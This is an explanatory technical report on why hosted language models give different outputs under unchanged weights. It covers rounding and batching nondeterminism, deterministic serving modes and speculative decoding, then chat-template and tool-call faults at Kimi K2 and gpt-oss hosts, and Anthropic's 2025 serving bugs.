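The noise was larger in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), where the server load was heavier and more varied. The accuracy of one unchanged instruction on GSM8K ranged from 61.0 to 64.3 percent between runs, and up to 9.8 percent of individual results flipped. The flip rate was only 1.2 percent on a task that sorts bank customers' messages into categories, probably because a worked solution contains many more tokens, and so many more chances for a near-tie to go the other way. A two-point gain on GSM8K from a single run of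 a new prompt could therefore be noise.

The most widely cited figure comes from Yuan and colleagues, who tested four models on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve set-ups was 9.15 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The model may also be unusually sensitive, since Pape and colleagues note that it can start repeating itself at temperature zero.

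Yuan and colleagues could remove almost all of this noise by calculating in 32 bits instead of 16. The share of MATH500 problems whose replies diverged somewhere across the twelve set-ups fell from over 90 percent in bfloat16 to 2.2 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. But 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time. Their LayerCast method uses 34 percent less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 only when they are needed for a calculation. Researchers can also reduce the noise by averaging over more runs. With 64 random samples per AIME problem, the standard deviation for the small reasoning model fell to 0.37 points.

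Pape and colleagues found that the numerical effects of individual optimizations changed scores on GPQA by up to about 3.5 points, or seven of the benchmark's 198 science questions. No optimization consistently raised or lowered scores. Ollama's much larger gap on GSM8K came mostly from default settings, which a user can correct.

### Deterministic modes and their price

Two of the most popular serving programs now have a mode that removes the effect of the batch. SGLang added one in the same month as the Feynman experiment. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests of 50 trials each, in which normal serving produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode always produced one. The mode also works at temperatures above zero. The customer sends a seed, which the server uses to generate the random numbers for sampling,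 so the same seed and logits always give the same token.

SGLang's mode has since become compatible with more features, but not all. According to SGLang's *Deterministic inference*, two of the three most common attention programs can reuse stored prefixes in this mode, but the third, FlashInfer, cannot. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still in beta, which its developers have tested on models including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. vLLM's mode switches off some optimizations and may be slower, though the documentation gives no figure.

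The available measurements vary widely. In the table below, 1 is the speed of normal serving. The first row comes from Thinking Machines Lab, the second from LMSYS and the rest from Xin and colleagues. The three groups did not all measure the same kind of delay, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Deterministic system | Model and hardware | Time relative to normal serving |
|---|---|---|
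| vLLM with batch-invariant kernels, after the attention kernel was improved | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.62 |
| SGLang, first version, two fastest attention programs | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.24 to 1.46 |
| SGLang, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, one GPU | 1.39 to 1.49 |
| SGLang, 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 3.1 70B, four GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 |
| vLLM, 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 3.1 70B, four GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 |
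| Detent | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 3.1 70B, four GPUs | 1.01 to 1.22 |

Xin and colleagues built Detent, so they have an interest in making the other two look slow. Some of their largest ratios come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. But their single-GPU figure for SGLang is close to LMSYS's, and the deterministic modes were still slower than Detent in tests where the queues did not grow. The slowdown on large models is probably well above LMSYS's average of 34 percent.

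Detent keeps the fast kernels. Many of these are already batch-invariant, but outputs can change when the serving program switches kernels between batches. Before serving begins, Detent fixes the few values that determine which kernel is used, tuning them for the traffic the operator expects. If the traffic is different, the server can be much slower. In the worst case Xin and colleagues tested, settings tuned for chat took 4.17 times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents.

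All of these modes guarantee the same bits only within one deployment. A different type of GPU, a different number of GPUs or a new software version can change the order of addition. With some quantized models, the server rounds activations to 8 bits and may use one scale for the whole batch, so an outlier in one customer's request makes the rounding coarser for everyone else's. Fixing the order of addition doesn't prevent this, so the server also has to use fixed scales or a separate scale for each token.

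Much of the demand for bit-for-bit identical results comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a serving program writes answers with the current weights, and a separate training program adjusts the weights based on how good the answers were. If the two programs compute slightly different probabilities, the trainer is adjusting a slightly different model from the one that wrote the answers. Xin and colleagues tested the effect on a training recipe already known to be unstable in bfloat16. Average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps with ordinary serving, but rose to 0.843 when the two programs matched bit for bit. A statistical correction for the mismatch can also work, and Thinking Machines Lab used one to keep a similar run stable.

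Bit-for-bit identical results would also let an outsider check a provider by rerunning the same request. Without them, the outsider has to allow a margin of error.

### Speculative decoding

Large models generate text slowly because the server must read the weights from memory for every new token. Checking several tokens in one pass takes little longer than producing one, so speculative decoding uses a small, fast draft model to propose the next few tokens. The named model then computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass, and these probabilities determine which tokens are kept.

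The draft model often disagrees with the named model, so the server needs a rule for accepting its proposals. Let p(x) be the named model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The draft model draws a token x from q, and the server accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from what is called the residual distribution:

r(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ_y max(0, p(y) − q(y))

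This contains only the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely, in proportion to the shortfall.

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The named model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes "yes" 80 percent of the time, and the server accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so an accepted "yes" occurs with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The draft model proposes "no" 20 percent of the time, and the server always accepts it because 0.4/0.2 is greater than 1. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, the server rejects a "yes" and samples from the residual distribution. That distribution gives "no" a probability of 1, because "no" is the only token with a lower probability under the draft model than under the named model. The total probability of "no" is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and both output probabilities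 match the named model's exactly.

The same argument works for any p and q. The server outputs x by accepting it with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The overall chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ_y min(p(y), q(y)). Because the probabilities in p add up to 1, this equals Σ_y max(0, p(y) − q(y)), the denominator of r. The two cancel, and the total probability of x is

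min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

For several draft tokens, the server applies the rule from left to right and discards everything after the first rejection. If it accepts them all, it adds one more token using the named model's probabilities, which it has already computed. With four draft tokens and an 80 percent chance of acceptance at each step, a pass yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096, or about 3.4 tokens on average. A poor draft model makes the server slower but doesn't change the distribution of replies. At temperature zero, the server keeps a draft token only if the named model gives it the highest probability.

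### Relaxed rules

A provider can gain more speed by accepting more draft tokens than the rule allows. In the example, suppose the server accepts "yes" with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75. It then outputs "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and "no" with probability 0.28. If it accepts every proposal, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the customer gets the draft model's distribution labeled as the named model's.

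*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) describes two published methods of this kind. Margin-aware verification accepts the named model's second choice when it is nearly as likely as the first. Approximate speculative decoding accepts mismatches up to a budget, and becomes the strict rule when the budget is zero.

The argument for relaxing the rule is that two nearly tied tokens are often equally good, so the customer loses little. Benchmark scores may well stay the same. But relaxing the rule always biases the output toward the draft model, while the rounding noise in the studies above had no consistent direction. A provider that does this can still truthfully claim to run the named model's weights on every request, but not to sample from the same distribution.

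### Same distribution, different bits

The proof above assumes exact arithmetic. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias promised identical outputs when they introduced speculative decoding in 2022, and Khan and R tested whether that holds on a real GPU. They ran Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16 at temperature zero on 150 prompts, with up to 128 new tokens each. They replaced the draft model with a simple program that guesses the next four tokens by copying from earlier text.

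Speculative decoding changed 90 of the 150 outputs, although the server followed the strict rule. Running prompts in batches of four changed 104. Repeating the ordinary method, which generates one token per pass, on 60 of the prompts changed none of the outputs. The cause is the same as in the Feynman experiment. A pass over five positions uses different kernels from a pass over one, and adds numbers in a different order.

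The replies diverged only where the top two tokens were nearly tied. Across the methods tested, the gap between the top two logits at the first difference was never more than 0.375, compared with a median of 3.12 over all positions. Few of the differences seem to have mattered. Of the multiple-choice answers that speculative decoding reworded, 52 named an option in both versions, and the option never changed. This small sample from a very small model can't rule out occasional changes.

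Khan and R tried recomputing a token on its own whenever the top two candidates were close, but 58 of 100 outputs still differed, compared with 61 without the repair. This was because the five-position passes had also written slightly different keys and values into the KV cache, and every later step used them. Rebuilding the cache one token at a time made all 100 outputs match, but it took about seven passes per token, compared with one in ordinary decoding, which eliminates the speedup that speculative decoding is meant to provide.

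A solution that needs less computation is to make every pass five positions wide and fill the unused places with dummy tokens. Outputs with and without speculation then agreed on all 100 prompts, at 0.75 passes per token. They still differed from the one-token method's outputs on 66 prompts, but there is no good reason to treat that method as the correct one. It chose a different token from a 32-bit copy of the model at 34 of 5,380 positions, while the speculative method did so at 24.

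Production software has run into the same difficulty. The vLLM project has a test that generates text with and without speculative decoding in batch-invariant mode and checks that the outputs match. monishver11 reports in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* that the test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs but passed on other types.

At temperatures above zero, speculative decoding uses extra random numbers to accept or reject drafts. The same seed will therefore usually give a different reply with speculative decoding than without it, even in exact arithmetic, although both replies come from the same distribution.

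### OpenAI rewrites the kernels of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 29, 2026) describes changes to nearly every part of this machinery for the company's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale and kept its name. OpenAI reports that the model autonomously rewrote and optimized the production kernels, which, together with wider kernel improvements, cut the cost of serving by 20 percent. It also ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model and managed the draft model's training, which made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. OpenAI now tunes batching and cache settings to each kind of workload and considers which type of chip is available when routing requests.

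Any of these changes can alter the order of addition, so the old and new servers may not produce identical bits. A better draft model leaves the output distribution unchanged if the server follows the exact acceptance rule, but OpenAI does not disclose which rule it uses. It also reports no comparison of replies before and after the changes. OpenAI says it aims to serve more tokens on the same hardware while preserving the intelligence and reliability that users expect, which is closest to a promise of the same task performance.

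OpenAI does name one tool for checking the new kernels, the Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan). Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)* explains that the tool replaces floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic in which the order of addition makes no difference. An engineer runs the old and new kernels in this mode and compares the results, which agree exactly if both kernels compute the same formula and will probably differ if the new one reads the wrong input or skips a step. One of FpSan's developers states in cp4space's *Schanuel’s conjecture and the semantics of FPSan* that the tool's guarantee covers matrix multiplication and most of attention if an unproved conjecture in number theory is true.

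This is a useful check, because a faulty kernel can do far more damage than rounding, as a compiler bug did to Claude in 2025. But FpSan ignores rounding by design. It would treat the two sums with 10^20 as equal, although one gives 0 and the other 0.1. It also doesn't model the precision lost when a kernel converts between two 16-bit formats. Triton's documentation recommends ordinary numerical tests for such errors. OpenAI may well have run them, since it mentions investing heavily in verification tools such as FpSan.

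The weights of GPT-5.6 are closed, so customers would have to compare new replies with ones they had saved earlier. But OpenAI does not say when it changed the kernels, so customers would not know which saved replies came from the old kernels.

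## Kimi K2 on other companies' servers: tokenizers, chat templates and decoding settings

Rounding and batching change a reply while the model is computing it. A server can also introduce errors before that, when it builds the prompt, or afterward, when it looks for a tool call in the reply. These errors can damage replies far more than rounding does. The best-documented case is Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025.

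Few customers can run Kimi K2 themselves. According to Moonshot's deployment guide, cited in *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the smallest installation with 8-bit weights and a 128,000-token context needs 16 large GPUs. Most customers therefore rent the model from a host, and some soon had problems. In a forum thread, *Groq kimi k2 tool call issues*, one of the first people to try the model on Groq, which runs models on its own chips, wrote that everything had worked smoothly one night but many tool calls failed the next morning. Someone from Groq explained that the company was adding many optimizations and would fix the problem as soon as it could. According to a later reply, several fixes had gone out and more would follow.

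In 2025, Moonshot AI released K2 Vendor Verifier, an open-source test that anyone can run against a host. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that the company built the test because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and customers had no easy way to check this. Moonshot wanted customers to choose a host on performance as well as cost and speed.

### Trigger F1 and schema accuracy

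The verifier sends a host 4,000 requests, each containing a conversation and descriptions of the tools the model may call. Moonshot has already recorded how its own service answered them. EvalScope, an open evaluation program, has a version of the test called *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which includes the half of the K2 Thinking requests that Moonshot has published. These published requests average about 4,300 characters, and the longest has more than 36,000.

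Trigger F1 measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. Let TP be the number of requests on which both called a tool, FP the number on which only the host did, and FN the number on which only Moonshot did. Then

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the two never call a tool on the same request. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's calls that fit the format the tool declares. One search tool in the test requires a list of queries, so a call that supplies a single piece of text instead of a list is invalid.

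F1 measures how closely a host matches Moonshot's service, which isn't always the same as good judgement. In one published request, a user chats about wallpaper and poetry while a search tool is available. Moonshot's service answered in plain text, so a host whose model runs a search loses points, even if some users would have welcomed the search.

Even a faultless host would not reach an F1 of 1, because a model that samples at random will only sometimes call a tool on a borderline request. EvalScope relays a rough threshold of 0.73 for K2 Thinking. If the host and Moonshot each made 1,300 calls, that score would mean that both called a tool on 949 requests and only one did on another 702. The test can detect a broken server, but it would miss many smaller differences.

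### Three faults between Kimi K2 and vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran the verifier on Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 with version 0.11.0 of vLLM. Moonshot's standard and Turbo endpoints had passed without one invalid call.

| Server | Tool calls made | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,301 | 1,301 | 0 |
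| vLLM, before the fixes | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

Most of the missing calls came from a prompt that ended too early. Kimi's chat template has an option that adds a few markers at the end of the prompt to open the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes only the options that the template function names explicitly. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra options, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then stopped right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. The engineer found the cause by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished string to an endpoint that applies no template, which eliminated most of the failures. Moonshot then changed a configuration file so that the function names the option.

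The template also mishandled messages with no text. When an earlier assistant turn consisted only of a tool call, its text field was empty. vLLM converts an empty field into a list with one empty entry, but Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it inserted the list into the prompt, with brackets and quotation marks, just before the old tool call. In the resulting prompt, the model seemed to have written a scrap of code before calling the tool. Moonshot rewrote the template to handle both plain text and lists.

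The remaining fault was in vLLM's tool-call parser. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as functions.search:2. To find the tool's name, the parser split the identifier at the full stop, took the second part and split that at the colon, which gives "search". But the model sometimes wrote search:2, usually because the conversation contained older calls in that style from another system. With no full stop there was no second part, so the parser raised an error and discarded an otherwise correct call. Correcting the two prompt faults made such identifiers much rarer, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser to the vLLM project.

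After Moonshot's fixes, F1 was 0.836. The report gives no F1 for the first run, but that run made only 248 calls against roughly 1,290 from Moonshot, so its F1 cannot have been above about 0.33. The number of valid calls rose more than fourfold, to 1,007 according to vLLM's table or 971 according to its text.

However, schema accuracy fell from 88 percent to 76 percent after the repair. With the broken prompt, the model seldom called a tool, but most of its calls were well formed, so a host that advertised only schema accuracy would have looked better before the repair. The report also lists an "overall success rate" of 99.925 percent, which counts every completed request, including those with an invalid call.

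### Same weights, different template

None of these fixes changed the weights. The vLLM project tells users to download Kimi K2 with a chat template newer than a particular revision, so two hosts can serve Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 with identical weights and still behave very differently because one downloaded it earlier. The old template worked with software that passed the missing option and supplied text in the expected form. The problem came from combining one template version with one vLLM version, and a host could run into it by updating either.

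A tokenizer fault has a similar effect. The marker that opens a turn normally has its own token number. If one version of the tokenizer fails to recognize the marker and splits it into ordinary tokens, the prompt text looks the same, but the model receives several token numbers instead of the one it was trained on. The vLLM report therefore recommends comparing the final token numbers when nothing else explains a difference.

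Wu and colleagues divide a provider's claim into five parts: the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the serving settings and the API behaviour, including the format of tool calls. The vLLM deployment had the right family, version and precision, but the wrong serving settings and API behaviour.

### What Moonshot's own service adds

The remaining 318 invalid calls had a different cause. The model sometimes called tools that were not in the current request, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. The same weights would do this on Moonshot's servers too, but Moonshot runs a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name a tool outside the request.

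Suppose the model gives the search tool a probability of 0.6, a page reader 0.3 and the absent image generator 0.1. The Enforcer sets the image generator's probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33. The customer never sees an invalid call, but at that point the reply no longer follows the distribution that the weights alone produce. Moonshot's service also renames all earlier tool-call identifiers in a conversation to its own format before the model reads them, which prevents the confusion over search:2.

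At the time of the report, vLLM had no equivalent of the Enforcer, and the Kimi team was working to add one. A host that ran Moonshot's published files correctly on vLLM would therefore still have scored below Moonshot, because the verifier compares hosts with Moonshot's complete service, and Moonshot had released only part of it. Fireworks AI, which competes with Moonshot as a host, similarly writes in *The Benchmark Gap* that quality can drop when the chat template on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish weights, differs from what the developer's own service runs. Fireworks checks for such mismatches before it offers a model.

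These errors add up in agents, which may call tools many times in one task. If each call had an independent 76 percent chance of being valid, only a quarter of five-call tasks would finish without an invalid call. An agent can often notice the error and try again, but the customer pays for the extra tokens.

### Why Moonshot fixed the temperature

The complaints continued after Kimi K2 Thinking was released, and many concerned benchmark scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the complaints to misused decoding settings, such as temperature and top-p. Moonshot used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for all its published scores. Many testers set a lower temperature out of habit, because it makes most models' answers more consistent.

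If three possible next tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top two add up to 0.91, so a top-p of 0.95 keeps all three. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The top two now exceed 0.95, so the server discards the third token, which would have been chosen about once in eleven draws at temperature 1. Over tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, changes like this can lead to quite different answers. A tester who gets a poor score this way may blame the host or the model when the cause is a setting in the tester's own script.

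Moonshot now enforces the two values on its own service when the model is in thinking mode. It also checks that the customer's software sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request. If the software drops that reasoning, the model has to continue the task without it.

Moonshot AI expects other hosts to enforce the same decoding settings it does. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* tests five settings: temperature, top-p, the number of replies per request, and two penalties that make the model less likely to repeat tokens. The host must accept the default value of each and reject any other, because a bad value would otherwise worsen the answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

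Fixed decoding settings make hosts easier to compare, but they prevent customers from choosing their own. A customer may have good reasons to want temperature zero for a narrow sorting task, and a host that allows it fails the check even if it runs the weights correctly.

### The 2026 verifier

Wrong settings explained only part of the problem. Moonshot saw a large gap on one public benchmark between a third-party host and its own service, and further tests showed that such gaps were widespread. In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader tool, Kimi Vendor Verifier, along with the Kimi K2.6 model. It has six checks, and a host must pass the settings check before the others begin.

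| Check | Fault it should expose | Moonshot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Settings check | Host accepts wrong decoding settings | must pass |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | Broken image handling, found in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision, questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | KV cache bugs and quantization losses that show up in long answers | 98.4 |
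| Tool-call test from 2025 | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | compared by F1 |
| SWE-Bench, coding tasks | Failures when an agent works through a whole task | not given |

Outsiders can run only five of these, because Moonshot has not released its SWE-Bench check, which depends on a separate sandbox. Running the full set one after another took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. Much of that time probably goes to mathematics, because the tool runs each of the 30 AIME problems 32 times and allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer. Short tests miss the faults it is meant to detect, since an error in the KV cache may have little effect until the model has written a long answer. The text-only audits of Llama endpoints in 2024 cost less than a dollar each, but they could not have found a broken image pipeline or a discarded tool call.

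Moonshot has also promised a public leaderboard of hosts, and gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do. Its engineers work with the serving projects vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers to fix faults in the serving software itself. NVIDIA used the verifier for the image benchmarks on its Kimi K2.5 page, with the same temperature and top-p.

### gpt-oss in August 2025

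OpenAI's first customers for gpt-oss had the same kind of problem. Two days after the release, *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation* (Liang, 2025) reported that OpenAI's Romain Huet had confirmed that performance and correctness could vary slightly between hosts. Artificial Analysis then measured the variation by running AIME 2025 32 times and GPQA Diamond 16 times on each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025), by the developer Simon Willison, recorded the results on August 15 and August 20. The table shows the median AIME score for gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort.

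| Host | August 15, 2025 | August 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Parasail's median was one problem behind the leaders, and Amazon's small drop may be chance. Microsoft's Lucas Pickup explained that Azure's gap of four problems came from an old version of vLLM, which ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at "medium". gpt-oss reads its effort level from a line in the prompt, so this was another fault in building the prompt rather than in the weights.

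CompactifAI's low score has a simpler explanation, which is that the company sells heavily compressed versions of open models. It claimed in a press release that these versions retain the original accuracy, but that is hard to reconcile with a score of 11 out of 30.

Amazon's shortfall had no public explanation when Willison wrote. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Durner found that Amazon's Bedrock service scored 6.3 points below the best host on GPQA Diamond, 10 below on AIME and 4.9 below on IFBench, a test of following instructions, but added that later measurements were higher. The speed of these changes supports Li and colleagues' conclusion, from their study of hosted models, that a measurement applies only to one combination of provider, model, task and time. For example, Azure's August 15 score reflected a fault that no longer existed on August 20, so it was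 not a sound reason to avoid Azure that day.

On its *gpt-oss* page, OpenAI introduces the guide *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* with a warning that getting the models to perform as expected might take some time. The guide comes with a set of evaluations, including AIME, and a compatibility test that covers things like tool-calling templates. Willison ran the AIME evaluation on a laptop, using the smaller gpt-oss-20b at low effort. Running each of the 30 questions eight times took about three and a half hours.

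OpenAI's own files had problems too. A user's post on Hugging Face, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, lists places where the published chat template departs from OpenAI's written specification, mostly in tool calling. Fireworks AI fixed a serious bug in the tokenizer logic and shared the fix. After rerunning the tool-calling benchmarks, it concluded that OpenAI had under-reported its own scores by 5 to 10 percent, though it said differences in the test set-up could explain some of the gap. Fireworks was selling its own version, which it called the best available, but if its conclusion was right, its endpoint differed from OpenAI's reference because it worked better.

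### Moonshot as judge and competitor

Moonshot has a conflict of interest because it competes with the hosts it tests, and each host's F1 depends on how closely it resembles Moonshot's product. When Moonshot announced the K2 Thinking results, it also promoted its own service, citing an evaluation by Andon Labs as independent confirmation that the official service gives "a major performance boost" in tool calling. Some of that boost came from the service's Enforcer, which rivals could not download because it was not in the published files.

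Several facts count in Moonshot's favour. The tool-call test is public, so a host can rerun it and dispute the result. Schema accuracy and the mathematics scores don't depend on how Moonshot's model behaves. The company changed its own template after vLLM's report showed that it was fragile, which helped every competitor that uses vLLM. Artificial Analysis also found large differences between hosts of gpt-oss, a model in which Moonshot has no stake. Groq and Azure fixed their faults without denying them. A low score is therefore good evidence that a host has something to investigate, but much weaker evidence that it has cheated.

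Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent point out that a host can also score high by recognizing a fixed set of test requests and answering those carefully while treating other customers worse. They built a different test, which requests a single token 50 times in each of 12 contexts and compares the answers with the developer's own probabilities. When they applied it to a DeepSeek model in 2026, all six third-party hosts differed measurably from DeepSeek's official service, while the official service showed no measurable difference when tested against itself. The size of the difference had little relation to the hosts' scores on GPQA Diamond. The test covers only generated text, so a host could pass it and still lose tool calls as vLLM did.

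TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* reports that Moonshot closed kimi-k2.6 to new users on October 31, 2026, and plans to retire its K2 models, and with them its reference service, by the end of December. Other hosts can keep serving the weights after that, but an auditor will have to rely on the answers Moonshot has already recorded, or run a private copy and decide which of Moonshot's additions to include.

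## Claude's quality faults of 2025 and 2026: bugs under unchanged weights

Moonshot's tests compare other providers' services with the developer's own, but a developer's service can break too. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that replies had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, traced the complaints to three bugs in the company's serving systems. Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account of three changes to its coding product. Anthropic did not report a change to any model's weights in either case.

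Anthropic serves Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own optimized software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying it has "strict equivalence standards" across them. Anthropic says it aims for equal quality on every platform, which means the same task performance but not bit-identical results.

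Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered, in a comment that InfoQ also quotes, whether this flexibility was worth slower development for Anthropic and lower reliability for its customers. Anthropic has not narrowed its hardware mix much. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) describes about $800 billion of contracts for TPUs and GPUs.

### Misrouted requests and stray characters

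On August 5, Anthropic's router began sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers. The misrouted share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18 percent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

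The router also tended to keep a user on the same server, so one developer could get almost nothing but bad replies while five others noticed no problem. If it had chosen a server afresh for each request, a developer who sent 20 requests in the worst hour would have had about three misrouted.

Anthropic does not explain why these servers did worse on short prompts. Kellogg (2025) presumes in *Anthropic full postmortem* that they ran a differently trained version of the model. A commenter in the forum thread *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) suspects a compressed KV cache or a shortcut in the attention computation. If Kellogg is right, the misrouted requests went to different weights under the name Sonnet 4, and only the other two bugs occurred under unchanged weights.

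One of those began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its own TPU servers. An optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

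### How approximate top-k lost the likeliest token

The remaining bug was in the step that picks the next token. Claude's servers normally apply a top-p of 0.99 or 0.999, so they must first find the most probable tokens. The model is too large for one chip, and the probabilities are spread across dozens of chips. Sorting the whole list is slow because it requires moving data between them.

Approximate top-k is a faster way to find the k largest values. In the two-stage version that *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) describes, the program divides the list into buckets, keeps the largest value in each, and picks the top k from these survivors. Suppose eight tokens fall into four buckets like this:

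(0.50, 0.03) (0.20, 0.12) (0.08, 0.01) (0.05, 0.01)

The survivors are 0.50, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.05, so the program returns 0.50, 0.20 and 0.08 as the top three. The true third value is 0.12, which was dropped because it shared a bucket with a larger value.

A token drops out at this stage only if a more probable one shares its bucket. If tokens fall into B buckets at random, the token ranked i survives with probability

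(1 − 1/B)^(i−1)

With 1,000 buckets, the 40th token survives 96 percent of the time. The top token should always survive, because no higher-ranked token can displace it. Anthropic accepted small errors among unlikely tokens for speed, but on its TPUs the program sometimes lost the top token.

The history of this bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later found the cause. Claude computes token probabilities in bfloat16, but the part of the TPU that processes them is built for 32-bit numbers. XLA, the compiler that translates the code into chip instructions, therefore converts some operations to 32 bits. Two operations that should use the same value for the highest probability can then use different ones. Suppose one uses 0.4012 as a cut-off, while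 the other uses the same probability in bfloat16, which rounds it to 0.4004. The most probable token then falls below the cut-off, and the server drops it.

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed this mismatch, and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a separate fault in the approximate top-k operation. On TPUs, the operation returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, though the same code worked on CPUs.

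One such error can do a lot of damage. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and the server drops that token, the server draws from tokens whose combined probability was only 0.05. This can happen even when the weights and logits are correct.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code on September 4. It rolled back Opus 3 on September 12, and Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the bug in that model. It then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved more operations to 32 bits. The repair also changed the distribution of replies a little, because exact top-k can admit slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold. Anthropic advised that a few users might want to adjust their top-p.

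### Why the diagnosis took weeks

The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not begin to investigate until late in the month. Its benchmarks and safety tests had not detected the problem, possibly because the effect was too small. Even if every misrouted request in the first three weeks had produced a wrong answer, a benchmark score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, while the standard error on a 500-question test with 80 percent accuracy is 1.8 points. The real loss was probably smaller, because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server also can't detect a routing fault. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

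Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so users' reports contradicted one another. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. The company's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. The top-k bug was hard to reproduce even with an example, because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on.

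In an online discussion that InfoQ quotes, software engineer Mike Hearn was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. A test comparing approximate with exact top-k over many batch sizes might have caught the fault, though it might also have missed it because the fault depended so much on the surrounding operations.

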